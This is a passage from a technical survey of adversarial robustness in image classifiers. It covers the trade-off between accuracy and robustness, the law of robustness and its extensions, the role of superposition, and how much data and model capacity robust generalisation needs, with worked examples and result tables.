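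For these experiments they generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating each letter at random. Because they knew how each image was generated, they could attack it in two ways. The usual attack changes each pixel directly by up to 0.3. A realistic attack changes the letter's position, shear, scale or rotation and redraws it. They also used handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, for which they trained generative networks to approximate the set of realistic images.

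The usual attack moved images almost straight out of the realistic set. For the generated letters, the realistic image closest to an attacked one was nearly always the original. Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, both the test error and the success rate of realistic attacks fell. The success rate of the usual attack hardly changed, except against adversarially trained networks. The researchers conclude that robustness to realistic perturbations is essentially the same as generalisation, and that robustness to other perturbations is a separate property, which better generalisation does not harm.

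The first conclusion does not hold in general. The interval learner outputs −1 just to the right of each training point. Its inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every perturbation that stays in that range is realistic, yet its test error tends to 0 while its robust error tends to 100%. The correlation in the experiments suggests that real networks rarely make this kind of mistake on realistic images, but nothing guarantees this.

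More data made an ordinary network more accurate without making it less robust. It doesn't follow that making a network robust leaves its accuracy unchanged, and in the same experiments adversarial training raised the test error on the harder datasets. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn noise-like patterns that never occur in real images, on top of the actual task. With about 1.5 to 2 times as many training images, adversarial training on the generated letters reached the accuracy of ordinary training.

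Training on realistic attacks, by contrast, lowered the test error, especially when there were few training images. The benefit shrank for pictures of clothing, which the generative networks approximated poorly, but returned when the attack used known transformations such as rotation.

### How correct examples can raise the test error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding perturbed examples with correct labels, as adversarial training does, can reduce accuracy even in linear regression without noise, where a perfect robust predictor exists. This is surprising because correct information ought to help, and a flexible network should be able to learn extra patterns without getting worse at its original task.

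In their example, each input has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The true output is x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). An attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to an input or subtract it. Neither change affects x₁ + x₃, so the true predictor has no ordinary error and no robust error. The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and the learner picks the shortest, which is (0, 0, 1). This predictor gives x₁ no weight, so if x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on new inputs is 1.

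Now add the perturbed example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The shortest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The attacker can no longer change the prediction, but the weight on x₂ should be 0. If x₂ is independent of x₁ and has mean 0 and variance 10, the test error is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 10=2.75.$$

One correct example has nearly tripled the test error, but the robust error has fallen from about 3.6 to 2.75 if x₁ is normally distributed, so there is a trade-off between the two errors.

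The harm arises because the learner favours short weight vectors. This bias treats all inputs alike, although an error in the weight on x₂ raises the test error ten times as much as an equal error in the weight on x₁. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that adding correct examples cannot raise the test error if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if the examples together determine all the weights, so that this bias has no effect.

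Unlabelled inputs can fix the problem because they can be used to estimate how much each feature varies. In robust self-training, an engineer trains an ordinary predictor, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust predictor on both sets. In the linear case, this amounts to taking the predictors that fit the labelled data and resist the attack, and choosing the one whose outputs on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary predictor's. In the example, the candidates have weights (a, 1 − a, 1). The mean squared difference from the ordinary predictor is a² + 10(1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 10/11. The test error and the robust error are then both 1/11, or about 0.09.

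Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this always works for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. The robust error equals the test error, and the test error never exceeds that of the ordinary predictor. It cannot rise because the true predictor is itself one of the candidates, and moving from any point to the nearest candidate cannot increase the distance to the true predictor.

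The method has no such guarantee for neural networks, but it helps them too. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale and 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

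The fair comparison is between methods that use the same images. In that comparison, unlabelled data reduces the accuracy lost by making a model robust from 7.9 percentage points to 4.6.

Training for robustness to small shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees did not reduce ordinary accuracy, even without unlabelled images. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised both further, to 75.1% and 95.8%. This agrees with the experiments on letters, since a rotated photograph is usually still realistic.

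### Weighting accuracy against robustness

The loss of accuracy also depends on what training minimises. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on their split of robust error into ordinary and boundary error, has a separate term for each part. It minimises the average over the training examples of

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x')).$$

The first term is the loss on the unperturbed example. The second is large if the network's output at some point within the radius differs from its output at the example. This term pushes the decision boundary away from the data, and because it does not involve the label, it also works on unlabelled images. Both terms use smooth losses because minimising the 0-1 loss directly is computationally intractable. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms, as these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show.

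| β | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each further point of robust accuracy requires giving up more ordinary accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by 5. On MNIST, the same range of β lowers ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

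TRADES makes the trade-off adjustable but does not remove it, though one of its results supports the compatibility view. On a larger network, adversarial training reached 87.3% ordinary accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy, while TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6% and 49.1% under the same type of attack. Since TRADES did better on both measures, some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training was due to that particular method.

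### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods also aim to improve both accuracy and robustness. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a network, one on ordinary images and one on attacked images, and keeps a running average of their weights. Late in training, it periodically copies the average back into both networks to keep them from diverging. The averaged network is the final classifier, and it is no larger than a normal one.

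Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, start from an experiment on training images near the decision boundary, defined as those whose predicted class can be changed by an attack a tenth of the usual size. Weakening the perturbations of these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved its accuracy. Weakening the perturbations of all the other images greatly reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller perturbations near the boundary. It also makes two altered versions of each image, such as crops or reflections, and attacks both. Training then encourages the network's prediction for a blend of the attacked versions to match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones.

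Both groups tested on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8, using AutoAttack, the standard test, which combines four attacks. "Before" refers to adversarial training in the first two rows and to an earlier method called ReBAT in the third.

| Method | Network | Ordinary accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | ResNet-18 | 84.3% → 89.1% | 44.4% → 46.1% |
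| RAAT | ResNet-18 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 46.7% → 47.9% |
| RAAT added to ReBAT | PreActResNet-18 | 82.1% → 82.8% | 50.7% → 51.7% |

All three rows show gains on both measures, but RAAT's are only about a point each. The two papers' baselines for plain adversarial training on the same type of network differ by more than that, and Generalist's final robust accuracy is slightly below the RAAT paper's baseline. Generalist's gain of almost five points in ordinary accuracy is too large to dismiss as a difference between baselines. Some of Generalist's robustness gain may come from averaging weights over time, since adversarial training with only that addition reaches 83.5% ordinary and 49.9% robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18 in the RAAT paper's comparison.

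Other recent methods still reduce ordinary accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports higher robust accuracy with a modest drop in ordinary accuracy, and calls this a common trade-off in adversarial training.

Comparing robust methods with one another also hides how much accuracy they lose relative to ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 published robust classifiers and matched 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. About half of the matches across all the datasets are approximate. The robust classifiers were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 8 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at radius 4. Two of the 184 were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

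The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Its ordinary accuracy is still about six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier of any design. But in 2018 Tsipras and colleagues measured an ordinary accuracy of 79.6% and a robust accuracy of 41.9% after adversarial training at the same radius. Robustness at this radius therefore does not require accuracy to fall to 80%, and most of the loss they measured on CIFAR-10 came from the networks, data and methods of the time.

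### Can a learner find the classifier that exists?

The existence proof does not provide a usable classifier, because its formula uses the distance to every possible input of each class, which nobody knows. A learner could measure distances to the training images instead, but this is the nearest-neighbour method, which can be inaccurate even when the classes are separated. A new photograph of a cat may be more than 0.2 away from every training image of another animal but even further from every training image of a cat, so the method would misclassify it.

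Separation does not even guarantee that ordinary learning is possible. For example, a million points could all be far apart but have labels chosen by coin tosses. The formula gives a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier for these points. But training on 10,000 random examples reveals the labels of at most 1% of them, and accuracy on the rest is no better than chance, so overall accuracy is about 50.5%.

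Yang and colleagues reply that they claim only that the conflict is not inherent, and say that how to train such a classifier remains an open question. Photograph labels are also far from random, since classifiers trained in the ordinary way predict them well. To find out where robust training fails, they compared several training methods on the same networks, with a ten-step attack. The results for ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

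| Training | Ordinary accuracy, training images | Ordinary accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |

The second network is both accurate and robust on its training images, so it was large enough to represent such a function for those images, and training could find one. On new images, it loses half of its robust accuracy. Adversarial training also made the network much smoother near the test images, lowering its estimated rate of change from 426 to 26, but the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 6 points to 16. Xu and Mannor's account, in which robustness makes learning generalise, suggests the opposite should happen, although their bound is only an upper limit and does not rule this out.

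If poor generalisation is the problem, standard remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Adding dropout to TRADES on SVHN raised ordinary accuracy from 91.8% to 93.5% and robust accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, but ordinary accuracy rose only from 84.5% to 84.7%, still nine points below that of ordinary training. On MNIST, TRADES without dropout gave the larger of their two networks an ordinary accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training, and a robust accuracy of 98.7%. The two goals are thus compatible in practice on MNIST, an easy dataset, but on CIFAR-10 the claim still rests mainly on the existence argument.

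*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data needed. Morris and colleagues, whose theorem shows that the best robust decision boundary stays close to the best ordinary one, also prove a version for finite data, in which the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For ten inputs and a radius of 0.1, their condition requires more than 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constants. Their proof needs this many, but classifiers for real images may need far fewer.

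The smooth classifier may also require a much larger network than is needed to fit the training images. Finding a robust classifier can also be computationally hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes problems where there is enough data to identify a robust classifier, but no algorithm of a certain broad type can find it efficiently.

People who think robustness and accuracy are compatible can accept all of these limits, because the limits concern resources rather than a conflict between the two goals. Raghunathan and colleagues expect the conflict to disappear with unlimited data. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as the labelled training set grew, but at radius 8 a loss of about eight percentage points remained with all 50,000 images.

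## Does robustness need more capacity than fitting the data?

A model with about n adjustable parameters can usually fit n labels, because solving n equations generally takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of each input. This law of robustness suggests one reason why small networks might be fragile and why successful networks have far more parameters than recommended in classical theory. The law sets a minimum size for a smooth fit, but a network of that size may still not be robust.

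### The law and its conditions

Suppose that a model with p parameters predicts a number, that the labels lie between −1 and 1, and that σ² is the variance of the random part of the labels. If the model's mean squared error on the n training examples is at most σ² − t, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\; C\,\frac{t}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where Lip(f) is the model's Lipschitz constant and C is a constant, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound holds for all functions that the model can represent, whatever method trained it. A Lipschitz constant of about 1 therefore requires about nd parameters. A model with a hundredth of that number has a constant of at least about 10.

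The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant on them. For every function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance that its value at a random input differs from its average by u or more must be at most 2exp(−du²/(2cL²)), for some fixed c. With d = 3,072, L = 1 and c = 1, the chance of a deviation of 0.1 or more is less than one in two million. Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and suitably scaled normal distributions have this property. The data may also consist of several clusters that each have it.

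The law requires noisy labels, meaning that the same input could have come with a different label. Without noise, a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly. For example, if every label equals the first coordinate of its input, a linear function with d weights fits all the data with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The best possible predictor has a test error of σ², so a training error below σ² means the model has fitted some of the noise in its training labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that one could avoid the law's conclusion by stopping once the training error reaches the noise level.

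The law also requires that the parameters grow at most polynomially in n and d, and that a small change to them changes the function only slightly.

### Why a small model cannot fit noise smoothly

The proof works because a single smooth function has almost no chance of matching random labels, and a model with few parameters offers too few functions to try. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and take one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data. At least one of the two labels differs from the function's average value by 1 or more. By isoperimetry, the function equals that label at a random input with probability at most 2exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the training points have that label, and the points are independent, so the chance of fitting all of them is roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

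With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times the chance for a single function. A model with p real parameters represents infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to one of, say, 1,000 values changes the functions very little and leaves only 1,000^p, a number whose logarithm is about 7p. Unless p is at least of order nd/L², this bound is close to zero, so almost certainly no function in the class fits. A function that does fit must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p). The full proof also covers approximate fits, by showing that any function with a training error below σ² must correlate with the noise.

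Pruning a large network does not get around this argument. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, s replaces p in the bound, apart from a factor of log p. Bubeck and Sellke draw the same conclusion about distillation, in which a large network trains a small one.

The order nd cannot be improved in general. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere almost certainly lie at least 1 apart, so we can place a smooth bump at each training point that has the height of the point's label and falls to zero at distance 1. The sum of these bumps fits every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant. It can be described with n(d + 1) numbers, which are the d coordinates and the label of each point.

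### How many parameters image datasets would need

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so nd is about 154 million. The law requires about that many parameters to fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant of about 1, but resisting the usual attacks requires much less smoothness. If all inputs are scaled so that the cube of possible images has diameter 1, an attack that changes every pixel value by 8 on the 0–255 scale moves an image by 0.031. A score of 1 stays positive under this attack if the score's Lipschitz constant is below about 32. For a constant of 32, the law requires only 154 million divided by 32², or about 150,000 parameters.

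These figures also ignore the constants in the proof. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) works out an explicit version of the law. With the most favourable values for noise and isoperimetry, this version rules out a Lipschitz constant of 1 on data of this size only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters. The true threshold is probably much higher, but the law establishes only how the required number of parameters grows with n and d, not how large it is for a given dataset.

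Bubeck and Sellke call their estimates for MNIST and ImageNet highly speculative. They replaced d with an effective dimension because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows.

| Dataset | Effective dimension assumed | Parameters the law requires | Parameters in robustly trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 to 150 | 1 to 10 million | 0.2 to 3 million |
| ImageNet | roughly 2,000 | 10 to 100 billion | 0.1 to 1 billion |

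The MNIST networks come from an earlier experiment in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at three million. The law's prediction is closer to these sizes than the classical rule of one parameter per training example, though the jump happened below the law's predicted range. The law also raised the possibility that robust models for ImageNet did not yet exist simply because networks were too small by a factor of about a hundred.

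The ImageNet estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Bubeck and Sellke base it on 14 million images instead of the standard 1.28 million, and they also cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. Multiplying 40 by 1.28 million gives about 51 million parameters, fewer than the robust networks of the time already had. On these figures, a lack of parameters would not explain the networks' limited robustness.

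Other parts of the comparison are uncertain too. Nobody knows the noise level of these datasets, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest using the test error of a good ordinary model as a proxy, which is a few percent on MNIST. The law uses the Euclidean length of a change to an input, while the MNIST experiment limited the change to each pixel. Most importantly, the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, while the experiment measured robust accuracy on test images.

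### Data without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume nothing about the inputs except that they lie in a bounded region. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order √(n/p), without the factor d. They conclude that about n parameters may be enough for a robust fit, and note that a model with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

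The weaker bound is only a lower bound, so it does not show that n parameters are enough. Once p exceeds n, it adds almost nothing, since any function that fits noise must vary by some minimum amount over a bounded region. Data that satisfy isoperimetry still need about nd parameters. Without any assumption, the requirement may lie anywhere between n and nd. For data spread over certain k-dimensional curved surfaces, such as spheres, Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gives a requirement of about nk.

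Wu and colleagues also prove that a function that fits n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), no matter how many parameters it has. With 10,000 points spread over a square, neighbouring points are about a hundredth of a side apart. Their labels differ because of noise, so a function that fits them must have slopes of around 100. Wu and colleagues suggest that reducing a very large training set, or adding artificial input features to increase d, might improve robustness. But the bound applies only to functions that fit the noise. A learner that averages the labels of neighbouring points can stay smooth, and more data will make its average more accurate. The bound is also negligible for images, since n^(1/d) is 1.004 when n = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

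Peter's paper covers distributions in which extreme inputs are more common than isoperimetry allows. Its main example is the log-concave family, which includes the normal distribution and the more sharply peaked, heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. The original rate √(nd/p) still holds if Q, which is roughly p times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. This condition fails in the case of most interest, where p is close to nd and d is large.

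For larger models, Peter proves a weaker bound, proportional to √d · n/(n + Q). Under this bound, a Lipschitz constant of 1 requires Q to be only about n√d, which for data of CIFAR-10's size is 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Peter also shows that some log-concave distributions allow smoother fits than the original law would. That construction applies only when Q is more than 268 million times n, so it doesn't settle what happens at realistic sizes.

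### Networks with unbounded weights

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about two-layer networks, which have a single hidden layer of m units. They conjectured that if such a network fits n noisy labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/m), however large its weights are. The network has about md weights, so p ≈ md and this is the same rate as √(nd/p). Bubeck and Sellke's proof does not cover unbounded weights, because it relies on rounding the weights to get a finite number of functions, and rounding unbounded weights still leaves infinitely many.

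*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for activations made of straight pieces, including ReLU, the most common activation, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU unit bends the network's output along one flat surface in the input space. Bends along different surfaces can't cancel, because at most points on one surface, the units that bend elsewhere are locally straight. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope can change by at most 2L at any bend. Every smooth network of this kind can therefore be rewritten with moderate weights, even if the original weights were enormous, so the counting argument works again.

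Shmalo also describes a ReLU network with 2n hidden units that fits n well-separated points with a bounded Lipschitz constant, so the conjectured rate is correct at that size. The general problem remains open for smooth activations. Large weights of opposite sign can nearly cancel in such networks, so a network that computes a smooth function may have no equivalent with moderate weights.

The law is false for three-layer networks with unbounded weights. Bubeck and Sellke divide a sphere in d dimensions into 2^d regions according to the sign of each coordinate. If n is much smaller than 2^d, most training points are alone in their region. For every possible labelling of the regions, there is a reasonably smooth function that matches it except near the borders. A single parameter selects one of these functions. For random labels, some value of that parameter fits at least three quarters of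 the training points with a Lipschitz constant of order d^1.5, while the law with p = 1 would require at least √(nd). The counterexample uses an activation so complicated that Bubeck and Sellke could not write it down explicitly, and they leave open whether ReLU networks can do the same. It has little bearing on practice, where weights are bounded, but it shows that counting parameters is meaningful only if each one can store a limited amount of information.

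### A version for classifiers

A Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for a classifier that predicts by the sign of a score, because dividing the score by 100 reduces the constant a hundredfold without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, called class stability. "Stability" here refers to changes to the input, not to the training set.

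Suppose that the lowest test error in a finite set of classifiers is R*, and that a classifier from the set has a training error at least t below R*. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, its average distance to the boundary is then at most of order

$$\frac{1}{t}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

when p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, at least n, and d is large. With p close to n, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d. For infinite sets of classifiers, they prove a similar result about the average score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which is never larger than the average distance.

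This version connects the law to performance on new data. If a classifier has a robust error of 20% at radius r, then at least 80% of inputs lie r or more from the boundary, so the average distance is at least 0.8r. A classifier that fits label noise can therefore have a low robust error only if p is at least of order ndr², though reaching that size doesn't guarantee it.

To test the theory, von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training labels. They estimated the distance to the boundary by attacking each image with larger and larger perturbations until the prediction changed. Wider networks had larger average distances. The distances followed the same trend as test accuracy, unlike standard measures based on the size of the weights.

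On CIFAR-10, the distances levelled off in the wider networks. The largest fully connected network had about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd, so on the simplest reading of the law there was still room for improvement. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks were approaching the best classifier of their type, for which the distance to the decision boundary is finite. These networks labelled only about half of the test images correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about competitive classifiers.

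### Packing more features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism for how a small network becomes fragile, which the law does not describe. Many researchers who study the internal workings of networks think of each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If few features occur at the same time, the network can represent more than 20 by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly changes the readings of the others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many features at once so that it adds up.

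In a simple linear model with k feature directions spread evenly over m dimensions, an attacker using a perturbation of a given length can change one feature's reading by √(k/m) times as much as they could without overlap. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied how often the features occurred, because networks pack in more features when each one is rare. The networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable to attack, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, but some adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from that number.

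For real networks, there is evidence only about how changing robustness affects packing. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The rebuilt activations were more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests less packing. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But they couldn't change the packing in a real network to test its effect on robustness, and they acknowledge that they can't say how much of the network's fragility is due to packing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence in this area ranges from models with known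 features to indirect measurements in trained networks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that packing is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They trained small linear networks to sort inputs into up to 90 classes through a layer with a third as many dimensions. The attacks they found pointed close to the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. In a linear network, however, the predicted direction is essentially the gradient, which the attack follows anyway, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks. Their result on transfer is more informative. The share of attacks on one network that also fooled another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

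*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training does not always reduce packing, which is evidence against packing being the cause of most fragility. The number of features falls when the task is hard relative to the network's capacity, but it can grow when the task is easy. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studies the cases where the number falls and reports that networks drop the features that interfere most with others. Packing is thus a plausible cause of fragility in networks that are short of capacity, but so far the only direct evidence comes from small artificial networks.

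### Why enough parameters do not guarantee robustness

The sum of bumps that reaches the law's minimum size is smooth and fits every training label, but it returns 0 at almost every new input. This is because each bump vanishes at distance 1 from its training point, while two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.4 apart. The function therefore fails to learn even a simple pattern, such as labels given by the sign of the first coordinate with 10% flipped. Smooth fitting and robust prediction are thus different goals, and Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between them a "fantastic open problem".

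Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, show that a network can need far more parameters to be robust on new data than on its training data. If the classes are well separated, a ReLU network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can be perfectly robust on n training examples with input dimension d. They prove that low robust error on new data may require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even if a flat surface separates the classes perfectly.

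The construction places points on a grid with, say, ten positions along each of the first d − 1 coordinates. Each grid position has an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ if the label is +1 and slightly below ½ if it is −1, so an ordinary classifier only needs to check that coordinate. Points at different grid positions are at least 0.1 apart, so the classes are well separated, but an attacker can set the last coordinate to exactly ½. A robust classifier must therefore determine the label from the grid position, and with 20 inputs there are 10^19 positions. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so storing arbitrary labels for most of these positions takes a network exponentially large in d. The offset from ½ can be arbitrarily small, so the result holds for arbitrarily small attacks.

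This shows that separated classes do not guarantee that a network of moderate size can classify robustly. Li and colleagues also conjecture that robust test accuracy is low in practice because networks have limited expressive power, not because training methods are poor. The construction gives little support for this conjecture, because its labels follow no pattern across the grid and no learner could infer the label of one position from the others, whereas the labels of photographs do follow patterns.

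Li and colleagues also consider data on a k-dimensional surface within the d-dimensional space. A robust network then needs a size that is exponential in roughly k instead of d, and they prove a lower bound of order

$$\left(s\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2},$$

where s is the distance between the classes. For MNIST, they cite work that reduces the 784 pixels to about ten dimensions. With s = 0.1, the formula then gives about 2, ignoring constants. The measured distance between MNIST classes is over 0.7, which makes the bound lower still. The exponential growth is real as k increases, but the bound does not show that handwritten digits need a large network.

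*Does Order Matter* tries to connect smooth fitting to robust generalisation directly. If a function has training error E and Lipschitz constant L, its robust training error at radius r is at most (√E + Lr)². Its robust test error can't be lower than the noise level σ², so the robust generalisation gap is at least

$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{E}+Lr\right)^2.$$

With σ² = 0.25, E = 0.04, L = 1 and r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16, so a smooth function that fits noise must do worse on new data than on its training data. With r = 0 the same formula gives 0.21, so the gap comes from fitting noise, not from the attack. The paper also finds that the n^(1/d) rate of Wu and colleagues is the same for robust loss, except among functions with small errors, where the bound also depends on the perturbation radius. These results do not establish when a smooth fit predicts robustly.

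Extra parameters can even raise the robust error. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the N weights of the second layer. The true relation is linear with added noise, and the true weight vector has length 1. They derive an exact formula for the robust error after adversarial training in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion, and simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples match it closely.

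Without an attacker, the error is lowest when N is infinitely larger than n. With a weak attacker and noiseless labels, the robust error is lowest when N is moderately larger than n, and adding parameters beyond that point raises it. In one setting with at least 100 examples per input, the robust error rises with N over the whole range tested.

With a perturbation radius of 1 or more, the trained model always does worse than one that always predicts 0. This is little evidence about capacity, because an attack this strong defeats any model that uses the inputs well. At radius 1, an attacker can change the true function's output by 1, so even with noiseless labels the true function has a robust error of 1, the same as always predicting 0. The results for weak attacks are better evidence that extra parameters can do harm.

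These findings are consistent with the law, which applies only to models that fit the noise. Hassani and Javanmard argue that a robust model may do better if it does not fit its training data exactly. In the problem they study, the true function needs only d weights and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a small model can be similarly smooth if it does not fit the noise.

Robustness depends on the kind of model as well as its size. As Peter recounts, Bombari and colleagues proved in 2023 that in their setting, models with fixed random features stay fragile however many parameters they have. Another simplified type of network, the neural tangent kernel model, becomes robust once p reaches about nd, if its activation function is symmetric. When labels are noisy and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, capacity is necessary for a smooth fit, but whether it is sufficient depends on the model and how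 it is trained. Von Berg and colleagues list whether it is sufficient for ordinary deep networks as an open question.

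## Will more data and larger models bring robustness?

A network with enough parameters can still be fragile if its training set is too small to identify a robust classifier. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, was far more robust on its training images than on test images. More data is the usual remedy for such a gap. Since 2018, researchers have tried to work out how much more data is needed, and whether that and larger models would be enough.

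### Why robustness can take more examples than accuracy

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a simple problem with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of its d features. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of magnitude about 1, while σ is of order d^(1/4). Each feature alone is only weakly correlated with the label, but together the features nearly determine it. An attacker may change each feature by up to ε.

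The learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results, w, as the weights of a linear classifier. With one training example, the classifier's ordinary error is at most 1% with high probability. The learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples to achieve a robust error of at most 1%.

For example, suppose that σ = 60, ε = 0.25, and there are 100 million features, each with a mean of 1 or −1. The error rates are then roughly as follows.

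| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 150 | 0% | 47% |
| 175 | 0% | 0.4% |

After one example, each weight is a mean of size 1 plus noise of size 60, so the weights are almost entirely noise. This hardly matters on an unperturbed input, because the noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the new input, and the products mostly cancel over 100 million features. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by pushing every feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

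$$\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|.$$

With one example, the average absolute weight is about 48, so the attack removes about 12 per feature from the score, while the true signal adds only 1. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. With 175 examples, the average absolute weight is about 3.7 and the attack removes 0.93 per feature. The remaining 0.07 per feature is enough to keep the score correct because it adds up over so many features.

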